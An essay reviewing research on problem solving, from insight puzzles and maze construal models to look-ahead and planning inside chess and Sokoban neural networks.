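The experimenters counted unsolved problems as 300 seconds, so at least half the students failed the third type at first. Since every solution takes a single move, the number of moves can't explain the differences.

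The later times are weaker evidence. Knoblich and colleagues took the improvement as a sign that a relaxed constraint stays relaxed, but they had told students the solution whenever time ran out. Many may simply have reused a method they had been shown.

Another of their experiments avoids this difficulty by reversing the move. In VI = III = III, the solver turns one stick of the second equals sign to make a plus, which produces an ordinary equation. All 16 people who started with this form solved it, compared with 61 per cent of the 18 who started with the usual form. Putting two equals signs into the problems with an X made no reliable difference, so the two kinds of difficulty seem to be separate.

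People find one of the equations VI = III = III and III = III + III much easier than the other because of what they expect an equation to look like. The number of possible moves doesn't explain the difference, since both equations contain 13 sticks. Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich later used problems that took two moves, and varied both how well ordinary heuristics worked and how much the representation had to change. Success depended strongly on the change of representation and very little on the heuristics.

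*Resolving Impasses in Problem Solving* tracked people's eye movements as they worked on matchstick problems, and reports that these movements fitted predictions from constraint relaxation and chunk decomposition. This supports the theory, but eye movements alone can't easily show which of the two explanations is right. Someone whose gaze shifts from the numbers to the plus sign may have dropped an assumption about signs, or may have run out of numbers to change.

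Ormerod and Ross raise two objections to the theory. The first is that a solver apparently has to switch off their knowledge of arithmetic to find III = III = III, yet needs that knowledge to check the answer. This seems answerable, since an assumption about how equations usually look is different from the knowledge that three equals three. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that once someone relaxes an assumption, they could try endlessly many things, and the theory doesn't specify which they will try next. Knoblich and colleagues describe relaxation as "one of the mind's responses to persistent failure", which explains when it happens more clearly than how.

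### Several obstacles in one puzzle

In 1981, Weisberg and Alba told people working on the nine-dot problem to draw lines outside the square. People did so, but many still failed, which suggests that the square's boundary isn't the only obstacle. "When insight just won't come: The failure of visual cues in the nine-dot ..." (Chronicle, Ormerod and MacGregor, 2001) reports that visual hints did little better. Even people who had solved the puzzle before often couldn't do it again. In a 2006 study by Ormerod's group, 16 of 40 such people failed in two 30-second attempts, although 13 of the 16 drew lines outside the dots.

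Kershaw and Ohlsson suggested more specifically, in *Training for Insight*, that people get stuck because they are reluctant to turn where there is no dot. MacGregor's own experiments fit this explanation. Within four attempts, 88 per cent of people solved a variant that needed no such turn, but only 27 per cent solved one that needed a single turn off the dots.

Kershaw, Ohlsson and Coyne then argued in *The Fallacy of Single-Source Explanations* that it was a mistake to look for a single obstacle. Of 80 people who had practised drawing lines that turn in empty space, 12 solved the nine-dot problem, compared with 1 of 80 who had practised turning only on dots. Of 60 people who had learned the shape of the solution, 7 solved it, compared with 1 of 60 who had learned another shape. Both effects were statistically significant, but most people failed even with the training.

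Several obstacles would produce this pattern. If there are three, and a person has a one-in-five chance of getting past each, 0.8 per cent of people will succeed. Removing one obstacle raises that to 4 per cent, which is five times as many people but still very few. Removing two raises it to 20 per cent.

Kershaw and colleagues therefore combined the training. They also told people that the solution had the shape they had learned, and that they would have to draw outside the dots and turn in empty space. Success on the nine-dot problem rose to 40 per cent, but 12 of the 30 trained people who received this puzzle still never drew outside the square. When the experimenters shifted the top row one space to the right, so that the dots no longer formed a square, only 2 of 30 stayed inside. The look of the figure evidently holds people back even when they know they have to draw outside the dots,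 though the shifted version didn't produce significantly more solutions.

Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich (2014) combined the two theories into one sequence in *The dynamics of search, impasse, and representational change provide a coherent explanation*. A solver searches within their first description of the problem, fails repeatedly and reaches an impasse. If the description then changes, a new search begins. In the nine-dot problem, the new search has far more possible moves than the first because a line can now end anywhere on the paper.

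They gave people ten minutes and printed different hints on the puzzle. Some saw arrows inside the dots that pointed along a solution. For others, the arrows also marked the dot where three lines meet, and a last group saw two extra faint dots at the turns outside the square as well. The statistics they report imply these counts:

| Hints on the puzzle | People | Drew a line to or from a point off the dots | Solved it |
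|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 8 | 4 |
| Arrows | 34 | 10 | 9 |
| Arrows and meeting point | 34 | 15 | 15 |
| Arrows, meeting point and turns | 33 | 28 | 27 |

Arrows alone led hardly anyone else to draw lines outside the square, but nearly all the people who did so then solved the puzzle. Without hints, only four of the eight people who drew outside the square solved it. The extra dots mostly helped people get outside the square. This pattern fits the idea of two separate difficulties, as does the finding on Katona's problem that two hints worked only together. But eight people is a small basis for comparison, and the arrows give away much of the solution. Öllinger and colleagues acknowledge that the added information changes the nature of the problem.

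They also counted a line drawn off the dots as evidence that the representation had changed. Ormerod's program draws such lines by extending old ones, without first working out that the solution must leave the square. The experiment therefore supports the order of events, but it can't show what happens in people's heads at the impasse.

Proponents of the search account have made concessions too. Ormerod, Chronicle and MacGregor studied a puzzle in which people must rearrange eight coins so that each touches exactly three others. The solution requires stacking coins, but people keep sliding them around on the table. Fewer people solved the puzzle when the starting arrangement offered moves that looked useful. Ormerod's group concluded that a full explanation needs both inappropriate constraints and a process that steers people toward them. Öllinger's group found that heuristics predicted which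 coins people chose, but that the required change of representation was the main source of difficulty.

Öllinger, Volz and Szathmáry (2018), in *Insight and Intuition*, describe a related proposal in which the solver builds a coherent picture of the problem, searches it, and changes it after repeated failure. This is very close to the construction account of Schneider and colleagues but gives search a larger role. It still doesn't explain most of how the solver builds that picture. Representational change theory attributes the first picture to perception and past experience, while in Ormerod's program the designers supply it.

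### Measuring the feeling of insight

Ormerod and Ross argue that, over about the past 15 years, researchers have turned from how people solve such puzzles to how they feel when they succeed. Brain imaging encouraged this shift because it requires many short trials, and the nine-dot problem is slow and rarely solved. Researchers instead used anagrams and other word puzzles, and asked people whether each answer came with an "Aha!" The reasoning is circular if researchers treat that feeling as evidence of insight and then use insight to explain the feeling. Such reasoning also does little to help them decide between search and representational change.

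The feeling of insight is an unreliable guide. People sometimes have it about wrong answers, and in one study Ormerod and Ross cite, similar numbers of people reported it whether or not they had reached an impasse. In a 2018 study by Webb and colleagues, which Ormerod and Ross also cite, anagrams produced the strongest feelings of insight and classic insight puzzles the weakest, but in an earlier study by Webb's group, which Öllinger and colleagues summarise, the classic puzzles produced the strongest.

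Feelings of insight tend to accompany correct answers, but Ormerod and Ross think the way experimenters count failures exaggerates the connection. Someone who gives no answer can't report an "Aha!", so experimenters count every missing answer as a failure of ordinary analysis.

Other researchers watch what people do with real objects. When Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues (2024) gave people matchsticks they could move, taking a plus sign apart became trivial, and it could happen just through fiddling. In work on the eight-coin problem by Scarabusci and colleagues (2024), people absent-mindedly piled up coins, apparently to tidy them, and then saw that stacking was possible. They had made the new arrangement before they thought of it, and only had to notice that it was useful.

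## Planning a path through a maze: which obstacles people represent

In the insight puzzles, researchers had to use the moves people failed to make to infer how they described a problem. Mazes allow a more direct test, because researchers can ask people which obstacles they noticed. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) used mazes to test a theory that planning involves both construction and search.

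In Newell and Simon's account, a planner represents the full task and saves effort by considering fewer sequences of moves. Ho and colleagues propose that people also save effort by planning with a simplified version of the task, which they call a *construal*. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), which applies the theory to driving, gives the example of a driver who wants to overtake another car. The driver can ignore much of the scene, but ignoring the car in the passing lane could cause a crash.

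### Choosing which obstacles to keep

In the maze version of the theory, a construal *c* is a subset of the maze's obstacles. Its value depends on three things:

1. The planner finds the best route as if only the obstacles in *c* existed. This plan is written π_c.
2. The plan then runs in the real maze, with every obstacle in place. Each step costs one point until the dot reaches the goal, and the total is the plan's utility, U(π_c).
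3. Each obstacle in *c* costs one more point, because the planner has to keep it in mind. The number of obstacles in *c* is written |c|.

The *value of representation* is therefore

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

As an invented example, suppose a small maze has three obstacles, A, B and C. The straight route to the goal takes 6 steps, but A blocks it. An upper detour takes 8 steps, but B blocks it. A lower detour takes 10 steps and is open. C stands in a corner, away from all three routes. A plan that runs into an obstacle gets stuck and incurs a 100-point penalty.

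| Obstacles kept | Route planned | Result in the real maze | Utility | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Straight | Stuck at A | −100 | −100 |
| A | Upper | Stuck at B | −100 | −101 |
| B | Straight | Stuck at A | −100 | −101 |
| C | Straight | Stuck at A | −100 | −101 |
| A, B | Lower | Reaches the goal | −10 | −12 |
| A, C | Upper | Stuck at B | −100 | −102 |
| B, C | Straight | Stuck at A | −100 | −102 |
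| A, B, C | Lower | Reaches the goal | −10 | −13 |

The best construal keeps obstacles A and B and drops C. B is far from the lower route, but a planner who leaves B out will choose the wrong detour.

Ho and colleagues' model allows for people sometimes missing the best construal. It gives each construal a probability proportional to e raised to the power of VOR/0.1. In the example, keeping all three obstacles scores one point lower than keeping only A and B, which makes it about 22,000 times less likely. To predict how aware people will be of an obstacle, the model adds up the probabilities of all the construals that include it. The total is almost 1 for A and B and almost 0 for C.

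In the maze task, an optimisation chooses which representation to construct, and a search for a route runs inside it. Ho and colleagues call these the outer and inner loops. TheScienceBreaker's *How do people see, simplify, and solve problems?*, a short account for general readers, describes the outer loop as a search too. That description fits this task, because the experimenters supplied the grid, the moves and the obstacles, and a person only has to decide what to leave out. Building a situation model, as Schneider and colleagues use the term, also includes coming up with the parts.

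### What people noticed

The mazes were 11 by 11 grids with black walls in the shape of a plus sign at the centre. Each maze also had seven blue obstacles, so there were 2⁷ = 128 possible construals. In the first experiment, 161 people used the arrow keys to steer a dot through 12 mazes. After each maze, they saw it again with the seven obstacles highlighted one at a time, and rated how aware they had been of each on an eight-point scale.

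These ratings might reflect what people saw on the way rather than what they had considered while planning. So in the next experiment, with 162 people, the obstacles became invisible after the first move but still blocked the dot. Ho and colleagues then designed four new mazes with obstacles like B, which lie far from the best route but affect the choice of route. Half of the 156 participants rated their awareness, and the other half took a memory test. The test showed them two obstacles, and they had to say which one had been in the maze and how confident they were.

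Two further experiments hid each obstacle until people moved the mouse over it, so their mouse movements gave some indication of what they were considering while they planned.

All these results could also arise if people imagined routes through the full maze, without simplifying it, and remembered the obstacles they ran into most often. To test this, Ho and colleagues ran two search algorithms 200 times on each maze and counted how often each algorithm ran into every obstacle. One simulated whole routes from the start, while the other recorded the positions it had explored so it could quickly back out of dead ends.

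They also considered simpler predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the start, the goal or the path a person took. They put all the predictors into one statistical model and removed them one at a time to see how much worse the model fitted. A preprint with the same title, *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), gives the figures for the last three columns of the table below. These figures are changes in AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra predictors, and a larger number means removing that predictor worsened the fit more. R² is the share of the variation between obstacles that the construal model explains by itself, after Ho and colleagues fitted its noise settings to the data.

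| Measure | People | R² | Without construal | Without the better search model | Without the strongest other predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, first mazes | 161 | 0.53 | 499 | 30 | 1,080 |
| Memory, new mazes | 78 | 0.87 | 112 | −1 | 6 |
| Awareness, new mazes | 78 | 0.74 | 484 | 1 | 72 |
| Revealing with the mouse, first mazes | 167 | 0.42 | 292 | 95 | 163 |
| Revealing with the mouse, new mazes | 179 | 0.61 | 181 | 13 | 94 |

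The search models contributed little beyond the other predictors, except when people revealed obstacles in the first mazes. These models tend to predict that people will notice obstacles near the start and in promising dead ends. The construal theory made different predictions for the new mazes, and people's memories fitted it much better. This is good evidence against the idea that people simply search the full maze and remember the obstacles they run into.

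The theory doesn't explain everything people noticed, though. In the first experiment, an obstacle's distance from the path a person took mattered about twice as much as the construal model in predicting what they noticed. Even when the experimenters stopped people after two steps, distance from the best routes mattered slightly more than the model (244 against 204). People evidently notice what is near their route as well as what affects their choice of route.

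Ho and colleagues also checked whether looking at a maze or moving through it could produce the same answers without planning. One group watched for a red dot on patterns identical to the mazes. Another followed a trail marking an earlier participant's path. The construal model still improved predictions of the planners' answers after the analysis controlled for these groups' answers.

In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed two of these experiments and ran a new one with 35 people, whose eye movements they tracked. People who were aware of an obstacle tended to be aware of its neighbours too, whether or not the neighbours mattered. The researchers therefore adjusted the construal model by averaging each obstacle's score with the mean score of its neighbours within three squares. If an irrelevant obstacle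 scored 0.1 and its neighbours averaged 0.9, its score would rise to 0.5. The adjusted model predicted awareness better in all three datasets, although in the new experiment the adjustment helped only when the relevant obstacles were spread over both sides of the maze.

They also found, to their surprise, that people finished faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the original model. They suggest that the layout of the mazes may explain this. Still, the result is awkward for the claim by Ho and colleagues that people "optimally balance" simplicity and usefulness, because a departure from the optimum should not make planning easier.

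### Simplifying a maze without solving it first

The main objection to the theory is that choosing the best construal seems to require solving the whole problem first. In the example, the only way to learn that the plan based on A alone is worth −100 is to run it in the real maze, where it hits B. The model does this for every construal, so it makes and tests 128 plans with seven obstacles and would need more than a million with 20. A planner who kept every obstacle would need only one plan.

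Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, call this conclusion paradoxical because searching for a simplification takes more computation than planning without one.

Ho and colleagues anticipated this objection. They said that their procedure calculates what an ideal planner would represent and doesn't model what goes on in people's heads. This reply is legitimate, but the objection still applies to any claim that the theory explains how people save effort, because the formula measures effort only by the obstacles that a person keeps in mind and leaves out the work of choosing them.

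TheScienceBreaker describes two ways around the difficulty. A planner could start with the simplest construal and add obstacles only as needed. It could also use background knowledge to decide what to include, as when a chess player pays attention to the queen because it is the strongest piece. Such learned habits help less in an unfamiliar task, so Chen and colleagues developed the first idea into a working model.

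Their "Just-in-Time" model starts with only the moving dot, the goal and the central walls. It then repeats a short cycle:

1. It plans a route around the obstacles it currently represents, using a standard search algorithm with some randomness, and imagines taking the next step.
2. It checks that step against the visible maze.
3. If an obstacle is in the way, it adds the obstacle to the construal and plans again from there.
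4. It may forget obstacles that it hasn't needed for a while.

In the invented maze, the model would probably try the straight route, run into A and add it. It would then try the upper detour, run into B and add that too, and finally take the lower detour. It would not need to add C or compare the eight construals. If it tried the lower detour before the upper one, it would reach the goal without adding B, whereas the construal theory always predicts awareness of B.

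Chen and colleagues tested both models on the data from Ho's experiments. The two predicted people's memory of obstacles in the new mazes almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 for the Just-in-Time model and 0.93 for the construal model. The gap was larger when people had to reveal obstacles with the mouse (0.88 against 0.65 in the first mazes, and 0.95 against 0.74 in the new ones). But that task favours the Just-in-Time model, since nobody can judge whether a hidden obstacle matters before finding it.

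A different task separated the models more clearly. Fifty people saw a ball above a set of fixed obstacles and predicted which of five buckets it would fall into. In some scenes, the ball was certain to hit a particular obstacle but would have landed in the same bucket without it. In others, the ball had about an even chance of hitting an obstacle, and hitting it would change which bucket the ball landed in. The construal theory predicts that people will better remember the obstacle that can change the result, while the Just-in-Time model predicts that they will better remember the one the ball is sure to hit.

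People remembered the obstacle that the ball was sure to hit. Their memory correlated at 0.84 with the Just-in-Time model's predictions and at −0.65 with the construal theory's. In a separate control experiment, people remembered solid obstacles better than obstacles in the same positions that the ball would pass through, so position alone doesn't explain the effect.

These results partly support the explanation that Ho and colleagues argued against, in which people notice obstacles as a side effect of search. But Ho and colleagues' search models used the full maze, whereas the Just-in-Time model searches a partial one and repairs it when the search encounters a problem. Construction and search alternate, so the planner never has to evaluate a finished construal.

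In 40 randomly generated mazes, the Just-in-Time model represented fewer obstacles on average than the construal model. It also gave the best overall balance of route length, computation and memory under most assumptions about how much each should count. Planning with every obstacle did better when computation counted heavily and memory counted little. The evidence that simplifying saves memory is therefore clearer than the evidence that it saves computation.

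This answer to the objection works well for mazes because the obstacles stay in view and each one matters only when the dot comes close to it. On a blank mutilated chessboard, the missing part of the description is the colour of the squares. Checking where the next domino can go wouldn't reveal it, because colour never blocks a domino.

People also have to decide how much detail to represent. In a causal-learning task from *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), 70 people chose how finely to observe flasks while learning how the flasks worked. They chose medium detail 43 per cent of the time, fine detail 38 per cent and coarse detail 19 per cent. The paper's model also favoured medium detail, which was enough to meet the goals without adding too much noise. People who chose medium detail more often achieved more goals later, though this may be because better learners made better choices throughout.

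### Writing a small model on demand

In the mazes, everything that might matter is on the screen. With an ordinary question, such as who will win a boat race, no one can list in advance everything that might matter. The result could depend on the rowers' strength or effort, old oars, an injury or something else.

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, propose that people build a small, temporary model for each such question and then reason inside it. They implemented the idea with a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, which writes a program for each situation. The process has four main stages:

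1. The language model translates the observations and questions into code, with gaps for anything it hasn't yet defined.
2. It writes down background knowledge that seems relevant, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which factors depend on which.
3. It turns these notes into a probabilistic program, which can generate possible athletes and races at random.
4. The computer runs the program many times, discards the runs that contradict the observations, and takes its answers from the rest.

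In the first two stages, the language model generates and scores several candidates, and only the best one goes forward. In the third, the system keeps the first program that works. This is another way to avoid the objection to value-guided construal, because the system estimates what will be useful without first reasoning over everything it knows. However, a poor estimate can leave out something important, and later steps may not reveal the omission.

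Wong and colleagues compared the programs' answers with people's judgements about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. The first two experiments, with 78 and 80 people, differed in how fully the descriptions explained the sport. The third, with 20 people, added comments that other participants had invented. For example, when one comment mentioned a pulled shoulder muscle, the system wrote a rule that cut the athlete's pulling strength to 70 per cent after the injury.

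The programs generally matched people's judgements better than the same language model did when it answered directly or reasoned in words. The advantage was greatest in the third experiment, although there was little difference for biathlon. Wong and colleagues didn't test the stronger reasoning models then available, so the results support the view that writing an explicit model improves on this language model's unaided answers, but they can't show that current models need one.

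The system was also better at combining familiar parts than at inventing new ones. It had trouble with comments like one about an athlete who was fast until he rolled his ankle in the fourth match, and could handle them only after the researchers added an example program that put events in order. The researchers had supplied the missing concept, much as the designers of Ormerod's nine-dot program had supplied the properties it could vary.

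*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) suggests that the mind might write some of these models in specialised languages. To work out what another person wants, for instance, it could use a language that already has concepts for reasoning about goals and choices. This would make a suitable model easier to write, but we would also need to explain where the specialised language came from.

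Robots can use a similar method in cluttered rooms. In *LENS* (2026), a model that takes images and text lists the objects that matter for a task. The system drops the rest and can merge several objects into one if the robot can safely treat them as a unit. A conventional planner then works with the simplified scene, and the system revises it if the task fails. Merging goes a little beyond choosing a subset, since the merged object wasn't on the original list.

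The quality of a system's model limits what search can achieve with it. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compared planners in a small simulated environment. One planner looked three moves ahead using an AI-written program that reproduced the environment exactly. It scored 7.5, the same as a planner that used the environment itself, while a simple rule without lookahead scored 5.0 and random actions scored 3.8. A planner that used a language model to predict each next state scored 0. Wrong predictions may not account for the whole failure, because that planner could look only two moves ahead and the software treated any unreadable prediction as no change.

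## Chess: search by the program and search inside the network

The rules of chess determine exactly how a move changes the board, so players don't have to work that out. They can still differ in how far ahead they look and how well they judge the positions they foresee. Adriaan de Groot, the Dutch psychologist through whom Schneider and colleagues knew Selz's theory, studied which of these makes a player a master.

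### How far masters look ahead

In work published in 1946, de Groot asked players ranging from strong amateurs to some of the world's best grandmasters to think aloud while they chose a move in an unfamiliar position. The grandmasters considered better moves than the amateurs, but not many more of them, and they did not look much further ahead. In the position de Groot analysed most closely, four of the five grandmasters chose the best move, and none of the five weaker players did.

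De Groot also showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Grandmasters placed nearly all the pieces correctly. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon found that most of this advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random, so it came from familiar patterns and not from better general memory. This research led to the estimate in Newell and Simon's lecture of 50,000 stored patterns.

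Later studies corrected de Groot's finding about search depth. He had compared only a few players, all fairly strong. Neil Charness found in 1981 that better players did look further ahead, and so did Fernand Gobet when he repeated de Groot's task with 48 players in 1998. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden and colleagues used a simpler game, where players try to get four pieces in a row. They estimated depth by fitting a search model to people's moves rather than relying on what people said. With experience, people planned further ahead and overlooked fewer important patterns. Skill therefore seems to improve both search and perception, and de Groot's result is good evidence only that search depth can't explain most of a grandmaster's advantage.

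### Three ways for a machine to choose a move

IBM's Deep Blue relied on search more than any human could. It generated moves and replies, scored the positions at the end of each line, and worked backward on the assumption that each side would choose its best move. Its special-purpose chips examined 100 to 200 million positions a second. The scores were based on about 8,000 features, such as king safety, that its designers had chosen and built into the hardware. In 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½.

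DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced the hand-built scores with a neural network that had learned by playing against itself. The network outputs a *policy*, which gives each legal move a probability, and a *value*, which predicts the result of the game. Monte Carlo tree search uses the policy to decide which moves to explore and the value to judge the positions it reaches. The search returns most often to the moves that look best, and AlphaZero plays the move it has explored most.

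Training adjusts the policy to match how often the search explored each move, and the value to match the result of the game. The next search then starts from better guesses. This resembles Soar's chunking, since both turn search results into something the system can use immediately. However, Soar stores a rule for particular conditions, while training adjusts the network's outputs for all positions, including those the program has never searched.

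In a 1,000-game match reported in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 against Stockfish, then the leading conventional program. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (earlier titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without looking ahead. They took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had a newer version of Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds judging each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion judgements, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these judgements. To play, the network scores each legal move, and the software picks the one with the highest score.

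| Program | What it examines | Source of its judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 100 to 200 million positions a second | About 8,000 features chosen by people | Beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ |
| AlphaZero, 2018 | About 60,000 positions a second | Games against itself | 155 wins and 6 losses in 1,000 games against Stockfish |
| Network of Ruoss and colleagues, 2024 | About 30 legal moves per turn | Stockfish's judgements | Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against bots |

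The rating of 2895 is grandmaster level for fast games on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the much lower rating against bots. For example, people often resign lost games while bots play on, and bots may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

Memory can't explain the network's play, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that wasn't in the training data. The network found the complete solution to 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.33 per cent of which started from a training position.

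"Without search" needs some qualification. Scoring 30 candidate moves and playing the best is a one-step version of what Newell and Simon called generating and testing. The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning, because when several moves all looked certain to win, it could switch between plans without making progress. In such positions, the researchers had Stockfish confirm that the top five moves were winning and choose among them. Most importantly, the network learned to judge moves from billions of Stockfish searches, so search had mostly moved from the game to the training.

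Search during play still helps a great deal. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. The table shows both programs' ratings with and without search. The searchless network scored 2299 on the same scale.

| Program | Policy only | Value of each next position | With 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
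| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Leela with search was rated 440 points higher than its better searchless version. By the usual rating formula, a player with that lead should score about 93 per cent against the weaker one.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) describes chess-specific networks that outperform those of Ruoss and colleagues at a similar size and with less computation. One of them finds Nigel Short's famous long king march and can recognise some fortresses, which are positions where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, revised 2026) calls Leela the strongest neural chess engine available, and Leela still normally plays with search. Networks have become much better at judging a position without search, which has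 reduced the computation that search needs but has not replaced search.

### Who turned chess into a tree?

All of these programs started from a problem that people had already put into a convenient form. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) argues that designers reduced playing chess to traversing a tree, a much simpler task for which methods already existed. On this view, the designers did the constructing and left the machine with the search. Roitblat makes the same argument about language models. He lists 17 human contributions, including the training data, the architecture and the choice of problems, and one machine contribution, the adjustment of parameters.

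This is right about the tree, since neither Deep Blue nor AlphaZero had to discover that chess consists of positions and alternating moves. Even Leela's network receives help of this kind. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the input for each square includes a list of the other squares that some piece could reach from it in one move.

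But counting contributions understates the machine's share. Adjusting parameters counts as one contribution, yet it produced AlphaZero's entire way of judging positions, while Deep Blue's designers had to specify thousands of features for theirs. DeepMind's later program MuZero also learned to predict the consequences of moves, so its search didn't need the rules. People still supplied the board, the legal moves in the current position and the goal. We know what people supplied to each program, but we can only learn what the networks built for themselves by looking inside them.

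### A future move inside Leela

Even without tree search, Leela's network chooses strong moves in a single pass from board to output. It might do this entirely by recognising patterns, but Jenner and colleagues looked for evidence that it also works out later moves during that pass.

The version studied has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates them. Components called attention heads pass information between squares. This layout lets researchers examine what the network stores at a particular square.

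In one of their puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If the network looks ahead, it should already be using information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles. They removed those that a weaker network could solve, since these might not require looking ahead, and kept those that Leela solved. This left about 22,500.

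For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on both boards, then copied one square's activations from the changed board's run into the original board's run. If the square didn't matter, the output should have stayed about the same. Copying the third move's landing square at layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct move from 50 to 13 per cent. Copying the most influential square in each puzzle, other than the changed square and the first and third moves' landing squares, would have lowered it only to about 37 per cent.

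One attention head often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. This connection is one of about 1.5 million in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it alone to zero was enough to lower a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent or less. Other heads follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook, and seem to help the network work out what the piece would do after landing.

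A third test used a *probe*, a simple program trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. The probe identified the third move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe trained on a network with random parameters.

Together these tests are strong evidence that Leela sometimes represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. They don't show that Leela searches, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and didn't test whether the network compares it with others. They had also selected difficult tactical puzzles. In 83 per cent of these, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern.

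*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines. The probes could still detect some information about the seventh move, though with low accuracy. The mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. The head that Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most when the opponent captured on the first move's square. In some other types of puzzle, no single head mattered much.

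Cruz also used 609 puzzles with two promising lines. Disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other. We would expect this if the network compares lines, but a network that recognised each first move by its own patterns could respond the same way.

### Solutions that the network finds and loses

Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's look-ahead can succeed without determining its move. They fed the activations after each layer directly to the output, which shows what the network would play if it stopped there. Playing strength rose from a rating of 351 at the input to 1082 at layer 10 and 2268 at the end. But in some puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the right move and the final output didn't. Some of these "forgotten puzzles" were immediate checkmates.

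The researchers collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and repeated the earlier tests on them, and look-ahead appeared to work normally. The correct solution involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the puzzles, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its later layers gave more weight to safety, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

To test this explanation, they changed the activations near the end of the network to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. The experiment supports the explanation but doesn't show exactly how the network represents safety.

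The network's value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the chosen one in 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. Trying both moves and comparing the results would usually have corrected the mistake. Leela's tree search chooses its move by making this comparison, and with enough time it recovers the puzzles. Inside the network, general habits sometimes override the result of looking ahead, which is a good reason not to call everything that looks ahead a search.

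### Plans in a box-pushing game

Researchers have learned more about how a network forms a plan by studying networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without a separate component for predicting what its actions would do. It runs three layers three times before each move and keeps a memory between moves. It solves more levels when it has extra time before its first move, which suggested that it was planning.

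In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the probes' outputs formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes appeared to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they changed when the way was blocked.

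The researchers then changed the plans in levels they had built with a short route and a long one. They altered the activations to mark the short route as unused and the long one as the route to take. The player took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of trials, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 per cent with random changes. Similar changes made the player push a box along the longer route in 56 to 81 per cent of trials. The plans therefore influence what the network does, though these levels were simple and handmade.

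Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on standard difficult levels. A probe could predict at least 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps in advance. They also explained why the player sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although it loses points for every step. The network had apparently learned to do this to gain time for planning. Its plan improves faster than usual during these circles, and making the player wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early ones.

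The researchers nevertheless distinguished having a plan from searching. They defined searching as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They found no sign that the network assigned values to competing plans, and concluded with low confidence that it didn't search. Low confidence is appropriate because their probe may have missed a value that the network stored in an unexpected form.

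Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to describe much of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, or channels, each laid out like the board. In some of them, a high number on a square means "a box here will go right", and others do the same for the remaining directions. The network builds a route as follows:

1. It marks the first squares of possible routes beside the boxes and the targets.
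2. It extends each piece by one square at a time, straight ahead if possible.
3. At an obstacle it produces negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase its last steps, so that another route can develop.
4. Where pieces conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

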